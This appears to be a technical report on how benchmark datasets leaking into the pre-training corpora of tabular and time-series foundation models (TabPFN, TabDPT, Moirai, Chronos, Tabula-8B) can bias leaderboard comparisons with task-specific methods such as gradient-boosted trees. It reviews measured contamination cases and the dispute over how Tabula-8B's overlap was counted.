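# Pre-training on benchmark datasets and the bias it brings to comparisons with task-specific methods

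## Pre-trained models, task-specific methods and the data they share

Pre-training on benchmark datasets can bias comparisons between machine-learning methods. The bias arises when developers train a model on a large collection of public data and evaluators then test it on a benchmark that contains some of the same data. Developers fit a pre-trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on many datasets before applying it to a new one. A task-specific method learns each dataset from scratch, using only that dataset's training rows. Only the pre-trained model can retain information about the test data from earlier training, so its benchmark score may partly reflect memory rather than skill. The bias can also occur with time-series and language models. Tables are the main case here because task-specific methods were the default for them for decades, and pre-trained models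 have only recently overtaken those methods on the standard benchmarks.

### Two ways to predict from a table

In a tabular prediction task, each row of a table is a case, each column is a property of the cases, and the method predicts one column, called the target. For instance, the dataset credit-g has 1,000 rows, one per loan applicant, and its target is whether the applicant is a good or bad credit risk. The task is classification if the target is a category and regression if it is a number. The evaluator splits the rows into training rows, whose target values (labels) the method may use, and test rows, whose labels the evaluator withholds until the method has made its predictions.

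Gradient-boosted trees are the best-known task-specific method. A decision tree sends each row through a series of yes-or-no tests on its columns and ends in a prediction. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new one to the errors of the earlier trees. The common implementations, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, all have settings that the user has to choose for each dataset, such as the number and depth of the trees.

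That choice takes most of the computation. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark this report uses most often, tries the default settings and 200 random alternatives. For each, it divides the training rows into eight parts, fits on seven and scores on the eighth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. That makes 1,608 fitted models for a single split of a single dataset. It then keeps the best settings or blends the predictions of several, which it calls post-hoc ensembling. All the fitting uses one dataset. The ranges of settings do reflect experience with other datasets, since they come from earlier papers and the methods' developers, but they carry far less information than millions of pre-trained weights can.

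A tabular foundation model is a neural network, pre-trained on many tables, that usually predicts on a new table without any change to its weights. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is the best-known family. The user gives the network the labelled training rows and the unlabelled test rows, and the network returns predictions for the test rows in one pass. In the notation of *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), this pass approximates p(y | x, D), the probability of each possible label y for a test row x given the set of training rows D. Predicting from labelled examples supplied as input, with the weights held fixed, is called in-context learning. It removes the tuning and moves the computation to prediction, where the work of comparing rows with one another grows with the square of their number. The size limits have still risen fast. The first TabPFN took 1,000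 training rows and 100 columns, and Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) takes a million rows and, at most, 6,000 columns.

Such a model bases its predictions on the labelled rows in the input, which a boosted-tree method also gets, and on its weights, which retain information from pre-training that affects its predictions on every new table. Pre-training is meant to teach the model what tables tend to look like and how targets tend to depend on columns, and using that knowledge is usually legitimate. The problem arises when the weights also retain information about the particular table under test.

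### What the weights learn from

Developers fit the weights on a pre-training corpus, which may consist of real tables, of generated ones, or of a mixture.

TabDPT-Turbo, from the Toronto laboratory Layer 6 AI, is a current model of the first sort. Hosseinzadeh, Labach and colleagues (2026) started from all the active datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and filtered them down to 1,445; the original TabDPT had 112. The training procedure repeatedly picks a table at random, makes one column the target and a random subset of the others the features, divides some of the rows into labelled context and unlabelled queries, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions for the queries. The same table can be used many times with different targets. If it is also a benchmark dataset, the target may sometimes be the benchmark's own target column, and the queries may include its test rows.

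Pre-training on generated tables does not directly expose a model to benchmark datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pre-trains its model entirely on tables from a synthetic prior, a random generator of artificial tables. Real-TabPFN combines generated and real data by continuing the pre-training of a TabPFN model on real data. A later version, RealTabPFN-2.5, was still on the TabArena leaderboard in October 2026.

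The first tabular foundation models were trained on generated tables because developers had nothing better. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* that text and images are plentiful on the internet, but good public tables are scarce and tend to be small. They also cite evidence that accuracy improves faster with scale when the tables are real. Developers therefore have a reason to gather every real table they can find, and they have few sources to draw on.

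### Where the tables come from

Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, name four public repositories that shape which tables researchers use: the UCI Machine Learning Repository, OpenML, Kaggle and Hugging Face. Most repositories let anyone upload data and do little to check its quality. Researchers also scrape tables from the open web. TabLib is a very large collection of tables from the code-hosting site GitHub and the web archive Common Crawl, and T4 is a subset of TabLib that researchers filtered to train a language model on tables. Scraped collections also include repository tables, because people copy well-known datasets into their own projects and web pages, and T4 contains tables from evaluation suites.

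Benchmark suites come from the same sources as pre-training corpora. OpenML's maintainers and users built several of the most popular suites from datasets on OpenML, and later studies reused them, often with the same training and test splits. A corpus built by downloading all of OpenML therefore includes these benchmarks unless its builders deliberately remove them.

The pool of suitable benchmark datasets is small. To select datasets for TabArena, Erickson and colleagues went through 13 earlier benchmarking studies, whose lists add up to 1,619 entries. Merging entries that shared a name left 1,053. Two of the team then inspected these by hand against a set of criteria and kept 51.

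Many of the discarded datasets were the same data under another name or in another version, and 180 were variants of two families of artificial formulas. Others came from images, including at least 16 sets of handwritten digits or letters, or had too few rows, or had a licence that ruled them out. Near the end of the process 119 datasets were left, and 68 of those were dropped because a random split into training and test rows did not suit the task. The final count of 51 therefore reflects strict rules as well as scarcity. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) used looser rules, admitting tables with time order, groups, text and up to a million training rows. It searched the repositories and competition sites afresh and kept 142 of 1,128 candidates for its benchmark, BeyondArena. That is about 13% of the candidates, compared with about 5% under the stricter rules, though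 the total is still small.

The surviving datasets also recur from one suite to the next. For each earlier benchmark Erickson and colleagues counted how many datasets pass their criteria:

| Suite | Datasets | Pass TabArena's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 (classification) | 72 | 9 |
| OpenML-CTR23 (regression) | 35 | 8 |
| AutoML Benchmark | 104 | 15 |
| TabZilla | 196 | 13 |
| TALENT | 300 | 39 |

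The last column adds up to 84, but only 51 distinct datasets passed, because some appear in more than one suite. TALENT alone contains 39 of the 51. Given this overlap, a developer who pre-trains on one suite and reports results on another is likely to be testing on some of the same datasets.

One of TabArena's selection criteria makes it even easier for its datasets to end up in pre-training corpora. Every dataset must be available for automatic download, without an account, from a repository that also records the target column and the splits. Erickson and colleagues found that only OpenML met this requirement, and they uploaded datasets there themselves where the licence allowed. This is good practice for a benchmark because anyone can repeat the experiments, but anyone assembling a pre-training corpus can also download the complete tables, including the labels of the test rows.

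### How TabArena scores a method

Of TabArena's 51 datasets, 30 have two classes, 8 have more than two and 13 have a numerical target. TabArena scores methods on two-class datasets by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For datasets with more than two classes it uses log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, and for numerical targets it uses root-mean-square error. It evaluates every method on the same repeated splits, 30 for each dataset with fewer than 2,500 rows and 9 for each of the others.

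These measures have no common scale, so TabArena converts them into wins and losses. It compares every pair of methods on each dataset and uses the results to compute an Elo rating for each method, as in chess. If method A has rating R_A and method B has rating R_B, the expected rate at which A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. TabArena fixes the scale by setting a random forest (an older tree method) with default settings at 1,000.

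On the October 2026 leaderboard, which Cheng and colleagues reproduce in full, the pre-trained Kumo-Tabular led the 99 entries with 1,957 points, and TabPFN-3.5 had 1,859. Among the task-specific methods, the neural network RealMLP reached 1,476 and LightGBM 1,411, both after tuning and ensembling. The gap between TabPFN-3.5 and LightGBM corresponds to an expected win rate of about 93% for TabPFN-3.5. Such a lead doesn't by itself show that a model has seen the test data, since TabAbax, which was trained only on generated tables, had 1,676 points, 200 more than RealMLP.

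Elo counts wins and ignores their margin, so a tiny advantage repeated on many datasets can raise a rating as much as a large one. For this reason the leaderboard also shows improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is below the given method's, averaged over datasets. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes Elo as the main metric and improvability as the secondary one. The two can disagree, as when Kumo-Tabular was 9 Elo points ahead of LimiX-2 but behind it on improvability, at 4.39% against 3.32% (lower is better). The 9-point lead was far inside Kumo-Tabular's error bar, which ran from 1,858 to 2,118.

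A rating also has meaning only within its own benchmark. BeyondArena sets its 1,000-point reference at XGBoost with default settings. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM has 1,150 points on that scale, compared with 1,411 on TabArena.

### Overlap, leakage and an older use of the word

Overlap means that a model's pre-training corpus contains an evaluation dataset or data from the same source. Many papers call it contamination. The definition includes data from the same source because, as Erickson and colleagues noticed, datasets circulate under one name with different columns, preprocessing and even targets. Leakage is the unearned gain in measured performance that overlap can cause. A search can in principle establish overlap, but the resulting leakage may be large, small or nil. A dataset is clean for a given model if nobody has found overlap between it and that model's corpus.

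Data leakage also has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, which is a flaw within a single dataset or in how it is split. Tschalzev and colleagues find that many OpenML datasets contain columns that no method should use, such as a second version of the target or information unavailable at prediction time. Splits can leak as well. *Beyond IID* gives the example of a practitioner who wants to stop fraudulent payments as they happen. A random split would put later transactions in the training set and earlier ones in the test set, inflating the measured accuracy of any model that exploits the order in time.

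Leakage within a dataset, the older kind of flaw, can distort a ranking of methods even though every method receives the same flawed table, because methods differ in how well they exploit it. On two datasets with grouped rows, *Beyond IID* replaced the proper split, which keeps each group whole, with a random one. The agreement between the rankings under the two splits was 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, on a scale where 1 means identical order.

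Leakage through pre-training can benefit pre-trained models but not boosted trees, however long the trees are tuned. A curator cannot remove it by inspecting the table, because the table itself may be flawless. TabArena's rules exclude datasets with a target leak that cannot be undone, but a dataset that passes every rule can still be in a model's pre-training corpus. Overlap depends on both the model and the dataset, so it can change from one release of a model to the next. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues removed suspected copies of TabArena's datasets from the corpus of TabDPT-Turbo, and they state that earlier versions of TabDPT had no such check.

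## How overlap tilts a comparison, and by how much

When a tabular foundation model and LightGBM are compared on credit-g, a table of 1,000 loan applicants, with a three-fold split, both methods get the same 667 or so labelled rows and predict the labels of the remaining third. But if the foundation model's pre-training corpus included credit-g, its weights may already reflect all 1,000 labels, while LightGBM has only the training labels.

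### What the weights can hold

A network can memorise individual rows, so that it recalls an applicant's label from the columns describing that applicant. It can also retain how the columns relate to the target in a particular table, such as how the risk of default changes with the length of the loan. This helps on every row, including rows that were not in the corpus, much as a larger training set would. In both cases, the network must in effect recognise the table from the rows in its input, which is one reason overlap does not always produce leakage.

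How unfair the comparison is depends on which rows the pre-training corpus contained. If it contained the test rows with their labels, the score partly measures memorization. An evaluator would reject a LightGBM result if the model had been given the test labels, and should reject the pre-trained model's result for the same reason.

The objection is weaker if the corpus contained only the training rows. LightGBM is fitted to those rows too, so neither method has information that the other lacks. An evaluator could even give the pre-trained model the same benefit openly, by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on the training rows and counting the compute. The comparison is then unfair because the evaluator describes the model as predicting without any fitting, although its developers have already fitted it to this table. A user with a private table will not get that benefit. The result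 is also unfair to other pre-trained models whose developers left the dataset out.

With tabular data, this milder case hardly ever occurs in pure form. Erickson and colleagues create TabArena's repeated splits by dividing each dataset into thirds, using each third once as the test set, then reshuffling and repeating. A corpus that contains only the training rows of one split therefore contains all the test rows of the other two splits in that repetition, and about two thirds of the test rows in each split of the other repetitions.

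Forecasting benchmarks usually split a series at a date, so a pre-training corpus can contain the training part without the test part. A task-specific forecaster is fitted to everything before the split, while a pre-trained one typically receives only a window of recent values. If the pre-training corpus contained the earlier part of the series, the pre-trained model can also use what it learned from values outside that window.

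### From overlap to a leaderboard lead

Let the gap on a dataset be the pre-trained model's score minus the task-specific method's, so that a positive gap favours the pre-trained model. The clean gap is what the evaluator would find if the developers had kept the dataset, and everything else from its source, out of the corpus. The bonus is whatever overlap adds. Averaged over a benchmark, this gives

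measured gap = clean gap + s × b,

where s is the share of evaluation datasets that overlap and b is the average bonus on those datasets. If a quarter of the datasets overlap and the bonus on them is 2 points of accuracy, the measured gap is half a point too large. A search can often establish s. Nobody can observe b directly without a second copy of the model, trained in the same way but without the overlap, and outsiders seldom have one.

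The formula also works for win rates. Suppose two equally good methods meet on 40 datasets, 10 of which overlap with the pre-trained model's corpus. The pre-trained model wins all 10 and half of the other 30, which makes 25 wins out of 40, or 62.5%. The clean win rate is 50%, the share is 0.25 and the bonus on the overlapping datasets is 50 percentage points. Turning the Elo formula around, a win rate w corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(w / (1 − w)) points, which here is about 89. Other assumptions give other leads between the same two methods:

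| Overlapping datasets out of 40 | Wins on those | Overall win rate | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 56.3% | 44 points |
| 10 | 7 | 55.0% | 35 points |
| 10 | 10 | 62.5% | 89 points |
| 20 | 20 | 75.0% | 191 points |

Chance can also produce leads of this size. A fair coin comes up heads at least 25 times in 40 tosses about 8% of the time, so an evaluator who sees an 89-point lead over 40 datasets cannot rule out luck, let alone tell whether the lead comes from overlap or skill.

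Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the company's strongest version at the time, TabPFN-3-Plus in "Thinking" mode, beat every model from outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points on TabArena. Prior Labs pre-trained TabPFN-3 only on generated tables, so overlap does not explain that lead, but the lead gives a sense of scale. For overlap alone to create a lead that large between two otherwise equal methods, the pre-trained model would have to win about 21 overlapping datasets out of 40.

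Small leads are much easier to create. Between two otherwise equal methods, outright wins on two overlapping datasets out of 51 would produce a lead of about 14 points, more than the 9 that separated Kumo-Tabular from LimiX-2. (This is arithmetic, not evidence that either model's corpus overlaps with the benchmark.)

Overlap can raise a model's leaderboard rating even if the model already wins on nearly every dataset. Leaderboard ratings come from comparisons with many methods, most of them weaker than the model in question. Suppose the model beats a weak method on 90% of clean datasets. Overlap on a quarter of the benchmark can raise its win rate to at most 92.5%, which would increase its Elo lead from 382 to 436 points, because each extra percentage point adds more Elo points as the win rate approaches 100%.

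### Measured cases in forecasting

The best measurements of b come from forecasting time series, which are sequences of values recorded over time, such as hourly electricity use. A time-series foundation model is pre-trained on many series and forecasts a new one from its recent values, usually without any fitting (zero-shot prediction). Several developers have published lists of their pre-training data, and one group trained the same architecture on a corpus without the overlap.

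Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 published models. They found no sign that any developer had unintentionally tested a model on its own pre-training data, but one team's training set was often another team's test set. Hyndman, in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, reports that only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to pre-train or fine-tune any model. Comparing all these models on one public benchmark is therefore likely to favour some of them.

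Dataset names are little help in avoiding overlap. Meyer and colleagues traced the "Solar" dataset through several repositories. The Chronos corpus, which several later teams drew on for their own pre-training data, contains solar power records for all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals. The benchmark GIFT-Eval uses only the Alabama records, which its builders took from another repository and aggregated to intervals from ten minutes to a week. The teams behind two later models, TiRex and Toto, excluded the dataset as a precaution, and the TiRex team noted that it was hard to verify whether the data were identical.

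#### A benchmark with three overlapping datasets

*TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared pre-trained and task-specific forecasters on 21 datasets. Meyer and colleagues report that three of these were in the pre-training data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. On those three datasets, they put the advantage in mean squared error over the best models without the overlap at 47% to 184%. On the remaining datasets, the best pre-trained model's advantage was 0.3% to 14%.

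An error cannot fall by more than 100%, and Meyer and colleagues do not give a formula, but their figures make sense if they divided the difference between the two errors by the lower one. If one model has an error of 1 and the other 2.84, the difference is 184% of the lower error, but the better model's error is only 65% below the other's. Measured as a reduction from the higher error, the range becomes 32% to 65% on overlapping datasets and 0.3% to 12% on the others. The contrast is still large, but much smaller than in the printed figures.

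The errors that Li and colleagues published in a later version of the benchmark fit this reading, although they do not reproduce the exact figures. The clearest example is PEMS08, a dataset of traffic flow from 170 road sensors in California. Moirai, whose pre-training corpus included PEMS08 according to Meyer and colleagues, had an average error of 0.241. The next best pre-trained model, Chronos, had 0.697. Chronos's error is 189% higher than Moirai's, or equivalently, Moirai's is 65% lower.

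TTM's developers also pre-trained on PEMS08, but TTM had the worst error of the seven pre-trained models, 1.730. It has only 0.8 million parameters (adjustable weights) against Moirai's 91 million, so it may have had little room to store its training data. The best task-specific method, TimeMixer, reached an error of 0.292 after fitting on the full PEMS08 training data, which puts Moirai only 17% ahead. If Moirai's corpus contained just the earlier part of the series, this 17% is the fairer figure, because TimeMixer trained on that part too. If the corpus also contained the test period, neither figure measures forecasting skill.

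Meyer and colleagues describe two more cases, both from energy forecasting. Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested several foundation models on the Electricity dataset, which was in the pre-training data of all of them. With no group free of overlap for comparison, we cannot tell from the study how much the overlap helped. Montet, Pasquier and Wolf (2025) used a dataset of Spanish electricity data that was also in the pre-training data of the foundation models they tested. Chronos had a symmetric percentage error of 4.854, compared with 8.102 for TiDE, the best model that was not a foundation model. Chronos's error was 40% lower, but nobody knows how much of that advantage would remain without the overlap.

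#### Moirai with and without the overlap

*GIFT-Eval* (2024) comes closest to measuring b. The original Moirai's pre-training corpus overlapped with the benchmark, so the paper compares it with new Moirai models pre-trained on a corpus without the overlap. The original did better on most of the affected datasets, and its advantage grew with forecast length.

Meyer and colleagues report that the overlapping version's mean absolute percentage error was on average 8 percentage points lower for short forecasts, 15 for medium ones and 29 for long ones. By model size, its average advantage was 4 points for the small Moirai, 13 for the medium and 34 for the large. They say the original corpus contained only 0.1% of the held-out evaluation data.

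The table behind these averages seems to contain a copying error. For the dataset M_DENSE, the short and medium columns repeat the medium and long columns of the hourly version of Loop Seattle, another traffic dataset, for all three model sizes. Without the M_DENSE rows, the averages become 7, 11 and 23 points by forecast length and 4, 15 and 22 points by model size. The advantage still grows with both, but the large model's average falls by a third, from 34 points to 22. On medium-length forecasts for the dataset SZ_Taxi, however, the overlapping version was worse at every model size.

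The two papers also disagree about what overlapped. *GIFT-Eval* attributes the effect to leakage from the training sets, a milder kind, while Meyer and colleagues write that the original model was exposed to test data. If *GIFT-Eval* is right, exposure to the training sets alone can give a model a sizeable advantage over a zero-shot competitor. The corpora for the two versions of Moirai also differed in other ways, so some of the difference in results may have other causes.

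### Leakage between series from the same period

A forecasting model can gain information about the test period even if its corpus contains none of the test series, because many series respond to the same events. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), who trained on bus, road and train series of daily transport use in Madrid in 2024 and withheld the metro series. The mean absolute error on the metro was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the metro test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they ran to the end of that period.

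Nearly all the training series in that experiment were closely related to the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a case where few were, the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small network from scratch on 484 series, seven of them stock indices such as the DAX and the Nikkei 225, and tested it on the American S&P 500, which was not in the training data. In one version, the seven indices ended in December 2019. In the other, they continued to December 2020, so about 1,600 of the 205,000 training values carried information about the crash.

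Until May 1, the average error was 217 without the crash data and 190 with it, a reduction of about 12%. The version with the crash data was better in eight of ten runs with different random seeds, ranging from 10 points worse to 92 points better. After May 1, the averages were almost the same, 108.3 and 108.7, which suggests that the benefit came from the crash data itself and not from generally better training.

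The authors expect large foundation models to be more susceptible because they have more capacity and their corpora are more likely to contain related series. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. A task-specific method fitted only on data from before the cut cannot gain from later values of related series, so this kind of leakage also favours pre-trained models. Meyer and colleagues count it as the same kind of leakage when a model is trained on one sampling frequency and tested on another, such as hourly and daily versions of the same measurements.

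### Why difficulty confuses the figures

It is tempting to take the 32% to 65% advantage on overlapping datasets, subtract the 0.3% to 12% on the others, and call the rest leakage. The formula shows what that subtraction actually yields:

gap on overlapping datasets − gap on clean datasets = b + (clean gap on the overlapping datasets − clean gap on the others).

The term in brackets is zero only if the model would have had the same lead on both groups without any overlap. But datasets are not included in a corpus at random, and widely used ones may be larger, older or more regular than the rest.

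On PEMS08, it can be hard to separate the effect of leakage from that of architecture. The dataset's 170 sensors are strongly correlated, and Li and colleagues found that Moirai, which models the relations between series, did well on strongly correlated datasets, so its architecture might explain its lead. But Moirai came fourth on Electricity and second on Traffic, which are about as strongly correlated as PEMS08. We can't tell from these results how much of the 65% is due to leakage.

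*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compares Chronos's forecasts on rainfall data from its training corpus with its forecasts on similar data outside it. The corpus contains daily rainfall from some US weather stations but not from neighbouring stations in the same network. The researchers took 299 stretches of 576 days from the first group, matched them value by value with the released training files, and compared them with 300 stretches from the neighbours in the same years. Chronos received the first 512 days of each stretch and forecast the last 64.

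Chronos had a higher loss on the stations in its corpus than on the others. This held for all four sizes of the model, and the difference was about 4% for the version with 46 million parameters. Five models from three other families, whose published corpora do not list these stations, also had higher losses on them, so the difference lies in the stations' rainfall. After an adjustment for difficulty, the data were compatible with exposure lowering the loss by at most 5% to 6%. The adjustment assumes that no other difference between the stations matters, and the study could reliably have detected only a true effect of 11.5% or more.

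Recent data, which cannot have been in the corpus, would have been a poor substitute for the neighbouring stations. Yang and colleagues also tested the neighbours' rainfall from June 2024 onward and found it easier to forecast than the same stations' earlier rainfall, by about twice the difference between the two original groups. Even without a model, simple statistics of the raw series were enough to distinguish the two periods. A before-and-after comparison would therefore mostly have measured how rainfall changed over a decade.

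#### How many exposures it takes

A second experiment in the same paper helps explain the small effect on rainfall. The researchers continued training six models on a corpus into which they had inserted certain stretches of rainfall data a known number of times. Exact copies left a detectable trace after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model. For the 46-million-parameter Chronos, the extra improvement in loss was 2.2% after 10 exposures and 17% after 20. The researchers estimate that Chronos's original pre-training included each day of these records about once and almost never included a whole 576-day stretch.

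The small Moirai showed no detectable effect from exact copies, even after 320 exposures. This fits the retraining results, in which it gained least from overlap, but is little evidence about the large Moirai, which the researchers could not train stably. TimesFM was the only family with clear effects from near-copies and from blends of two series, so related data may matter almost as much for it as the test data themselves.

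These thresholds do not carry over directly to tables. TabDPT-Turbo trains repeatedly on the same 1,445 tables, so each table probably gets far more exposure than a single rainfall record gets in a corpus of time series, which is worrying. The changing targets reduce this concern, since only some of those passes teach the relation that the benchmark tests.

Evidence from language models suggests that including test data in pre-training lowers the test loss before it raises the score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added known numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, to pre-training corpora. With up to about 10 copies, the models performed much as they did without any. At about 100 copies, performance jumped to the ceiling. But a single copy lowered the test loss of almost all models below the estimated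 minimum achievable by training on the uncontaminated corpus.

On a tabular leaderboard, this difference between loss and score matters most for datasets with more than two classes, which TabArena scores by log-loss. On these datasets, a small amount of memorization could let a model outscore an equally good rival without changing any predicted label. This would happen only where the two methods were already nearly tied, which is consistent with audits of tabular benchmarks in which removing the overlapping datasets changed the rankings little.

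## What counts as overlap, shown by the dispute over Tabula-8B

Tabula-8B's developers searched the tabular model's training data for copies of the tables on which they had tested it, and concluded that overlap had not inflated their results. Two years later, another team also searched the data and found copies of most of the tables on which the model had scored best. The teams disagree partly because they counted different things as overlap, and partly because it is hard to tell whether a copy in the training data affected the model.

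### The model and its first results

Tabula-8B is a language model that makes predictions from tables written out as text. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) describe building it from Llama 3-8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They continued its training on T4, a set of about 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows in total, which they had filtered from TabLib's 627 million tables. For each table, their software picked one suitable column at random as the target and wrote every row as short sentences, such as "The date is 2015-03-22." The model then had to predict the target's value, for instance by choosing the weather from sun, rain and snow. Only this value counted towards the training loss.

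The developers tested the model on 329 public datasets from five benchmarks. The largest group, 169 datasets, came from UniPredict, a collection of Kaggle tables with meaningful column names. Where the target was a number, they divided its values into quartiles and asked the model to pick the right one. The prompt contained up to 32 labelled rows, and XGBoost and the first TabPFN received the same number. With 1 to 32 rows, Tabula-8B's accuracy was higher than theirs by 5 to 15 points according to the paper's abstract, and by 5 to 20 points according to its main results. On UniPredict it reached an average accuracy of 60% with one labelled row, while the other two needed 16 rows to match that.

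A method trained from scratch can learn little from so few rows. Pre-training therefore helps most in this setting, whether the model gained general knowledge from it or memorized the test tables.

### Matching column names

Gardner and colleagues expected T4 to contain some of their test datasets, since both came from public sources. A search for exact copies would have missed many of them, because anyone who reposts a table may reorder its rows or columns. They were also less worried about individual rows than about the model learning a dataset's general features, which it could do from the training rows alone. They therefore compared column names. Their looser check flagged a test dataset if some table in T4 contained all of its column names. Their stricter check also required the two tables to have the same number of columns.

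Across the five benchmarks, the looser check flagged 102 of the 329 datasets (31%) and the stricter one flagged 62 (19%). The developers treated the first figure as an upper limit and wrote that at most a third of the benchmark tables might be in T4. But neither check can catch a copy with a renamed column. The search may also have been incomplete, because the developers say it covered all 1.55 million tables in T4 but elsewhere put the size of the corpus at 4 million.

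They then compared Tabula-8B's results on the flagged and unflagged datasets. Its lead over XGBoost was larger on the unflagged ones, and the number of matches for a dataset showed no clear relationship with the model's accuracy on it. They concluded that overlap had not inflated their results.

As in the forecasting comparisons, the two groups of datasets may differ in more than overlap. Here they clearly did, because XGBoost, which cannot benefit from T4, also scored higher on the unflagged datasets than on the flagged ones.

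The developers' explanation is that the check tends to flag tables with generic column names. A table with columns called "v1" and "v2" will match many unrelated tables, and one with "Date", "Open" and "Close" will match the price history of any company. Generic names also give a language model less useful information. When the developers replaced UniPredict's column names with "X1", "X2" and so on, accuracy with 16 labelled rows fell by 3 to 5 points. The flagged group therefore contained many datasets on which Tabula-8B would have had a smaller lead anyway.

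The check also put some datasets in the wrong group. False matches dilute the effect of overlap among the flagged datasets, while renamed copies raise the model's average lead on the supposedly clean ones. Suppose the check flags 100 datasets, of which 20 really overlap, and misses 10 overlapping datasets among the other 229. Suppose also that overlap adds 20 points to the model's lead on each overlapping dataset. The average bonus is then 4 points in the flagged group and 0.9 points in the other. If generic names reduce the model's lead in the flagged group by 5 points, its lead there will be about 2 points smaller than in the other group, even though overlap adds 20 points where it occurs. The developers' result is therefore compatible with either no leakage or a good deal of it.

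### Rows, labels and tasks

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in the ICML paper *The Illusion of Generalization*, searched T4 for the data themselves. They chose Tabula-8B because its developers had released the corpus, the weights and the test data. (They also reviewed five other influential papers on language models for tables and found that none had looked for overlap.) They reran the model on 165 of the UniPredict datasets, with four labelled rows in each prompt, and concentrated on the datasets where it was most accurate. Because T4 fills about 150 archives with millions of files, they could not search all of it. They looked instead for distinctive names, combinations of values unlikely to occur by chance, and facts that would be enough to solve a task.

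They found overlap for eight of the ten datasets with the highest accuracy. The overlap takes three forms, which require different searches and affect a comparison differently.

**Row-level overlap** means that the corpus contains rows of the evaluation dataset, even if the columns are renamed or reordered. The clearest case is a table of 753 American women, used to predict whether each woman is in the labour force. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 rows in T4. The column for the number of children aged 6 to 18 is "kids618" in the test data and "k618" in the copy, and the income column is "nwifeinc" in the test data and "inc" in the copy. If this was the only copy in T4, the column-name check would have classed the dataset as clean.

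**Label-exposing overlap** is row-level overlap in which the copied rows include the target value. A model can learn the answers from such rows, whereas it can learn at most what the table looks like from copies without labels. The labour table is also an example, since its copy contains every label, written as "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0.

The price histories of shares and cryptocurrencies show how often a labelled row can recur. One task is to predict the quartile of Bitcoin's closing price on a given day. The record for 27 May 2019 appears in three parts of T4 and the one for 20 April 2021 in four, each time with the exact closing price. Removing duplicate tables might not prevent this, because two downloads of the same price history that end on different days are different tables. Gorla and Puduppully also print a matching record from each of four other price datasets (Netflix,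 Tesla, Yahoo and a second Bitcoin table), but they do not report what proportion of each dataset's rows they found in T4.

The task in the Pokémon dataset is to predict a creature's main type from its name and battle statistics. The researchers looked up the 98 rows that a comparison model without table training got wrong, and found all 98 in T4 with the correct type.

**Task-level overlap** means that the corpus contains none of the evaluation rows but does contain other data that give the answers. The example is a log of workouts from the fitness company Peloton, in which the model has to predict the day of the week and the date is one of the columns. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for workout numbers, timestamps and instructors' names and found no matching record. They then found 844 records containing both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday". Of these, 637 came from logs of power grids, and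 most of the rest from bus schedules, reports of transit delays and data on mobile networks.

Matching rows or columns would not flag the Peloton dataset. It also falls outside the usual definition of overlap, because bus schedules and workout logs do not come from the same source. Whether the model's advantage is unfair depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. Anyone with a table of dates would benefit from a model that knows which days were Tuesdays, so this knowledge carries over to new data, unlike memorised labels for 753 women. But a high score on the task is poor evidence that the model can learn a pattern from the labelled rows in its prompt. The developers could not easily remove this kind of overlap, since they would have to discard every table that pairs dates with weekdays.

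The two remaining datasets in the top ten were a table of German football seasons and a list of online courses. A model that had never trained on T4 performed nearly as well as Tabula-8B on both.

### Two control models

That model was one of two controls that Gorla and Puduppully built to find out how much the training on tables had contributed. They started both from Llama 3-8B, the base model of Tabula-8B. They fine-tuned the first control, Alpaca, on 50,000 examples of general instructions and answers, none of which involved tables. For the second, Alpaca+Q, they added 10,000 rows from 20 of the quartile datasets to teach the model that answer format. This left 26 quartile datasets for comparing Alpaca+Q with Tabula-8B.

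They measured performance by lift, which is accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. Raw accuracy can mislead when one class dominates. On a dataset about strokes, Tabula-8B's accuracy was 94.9%, exactly what a method would get by predicting "no stroke" for everyone. Its lift was zero or negative on 65 of the 165 datasets. The average lifts, in percentage points, were as follows:

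| Datasets | Number | Llama 3-8B | Alpaca | Alpaca+Q | Tabula-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 119 | −9.4 | 1.6 | n/a | 6.5 |
| Quartiles, all | 26 | −16.7 | 5.6 | 25.8 | 34.0 |
| Quartiles, stock and financial | 12 | n/a | n/a | 48.2 | 66.1 |
| Quartiles, other | 14 | n/a | n/a | 6.7 | 6.5 |

On the classification datasets, Alpaca's average accuracy was 58.6% and Tabula-8B's was 63.5%. Gorla and Puduppully report that instruction training alone recovered 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. This figure overstates Alpaca's performance, because always predicting the most common class would have given about 57% accuracy, or 90% of Tabula-8B's. Alpaca's lift over that baseline was only a quarter of Tabula-8B's. Both models were weak, however, and Tabula-8B's median lift was zero.

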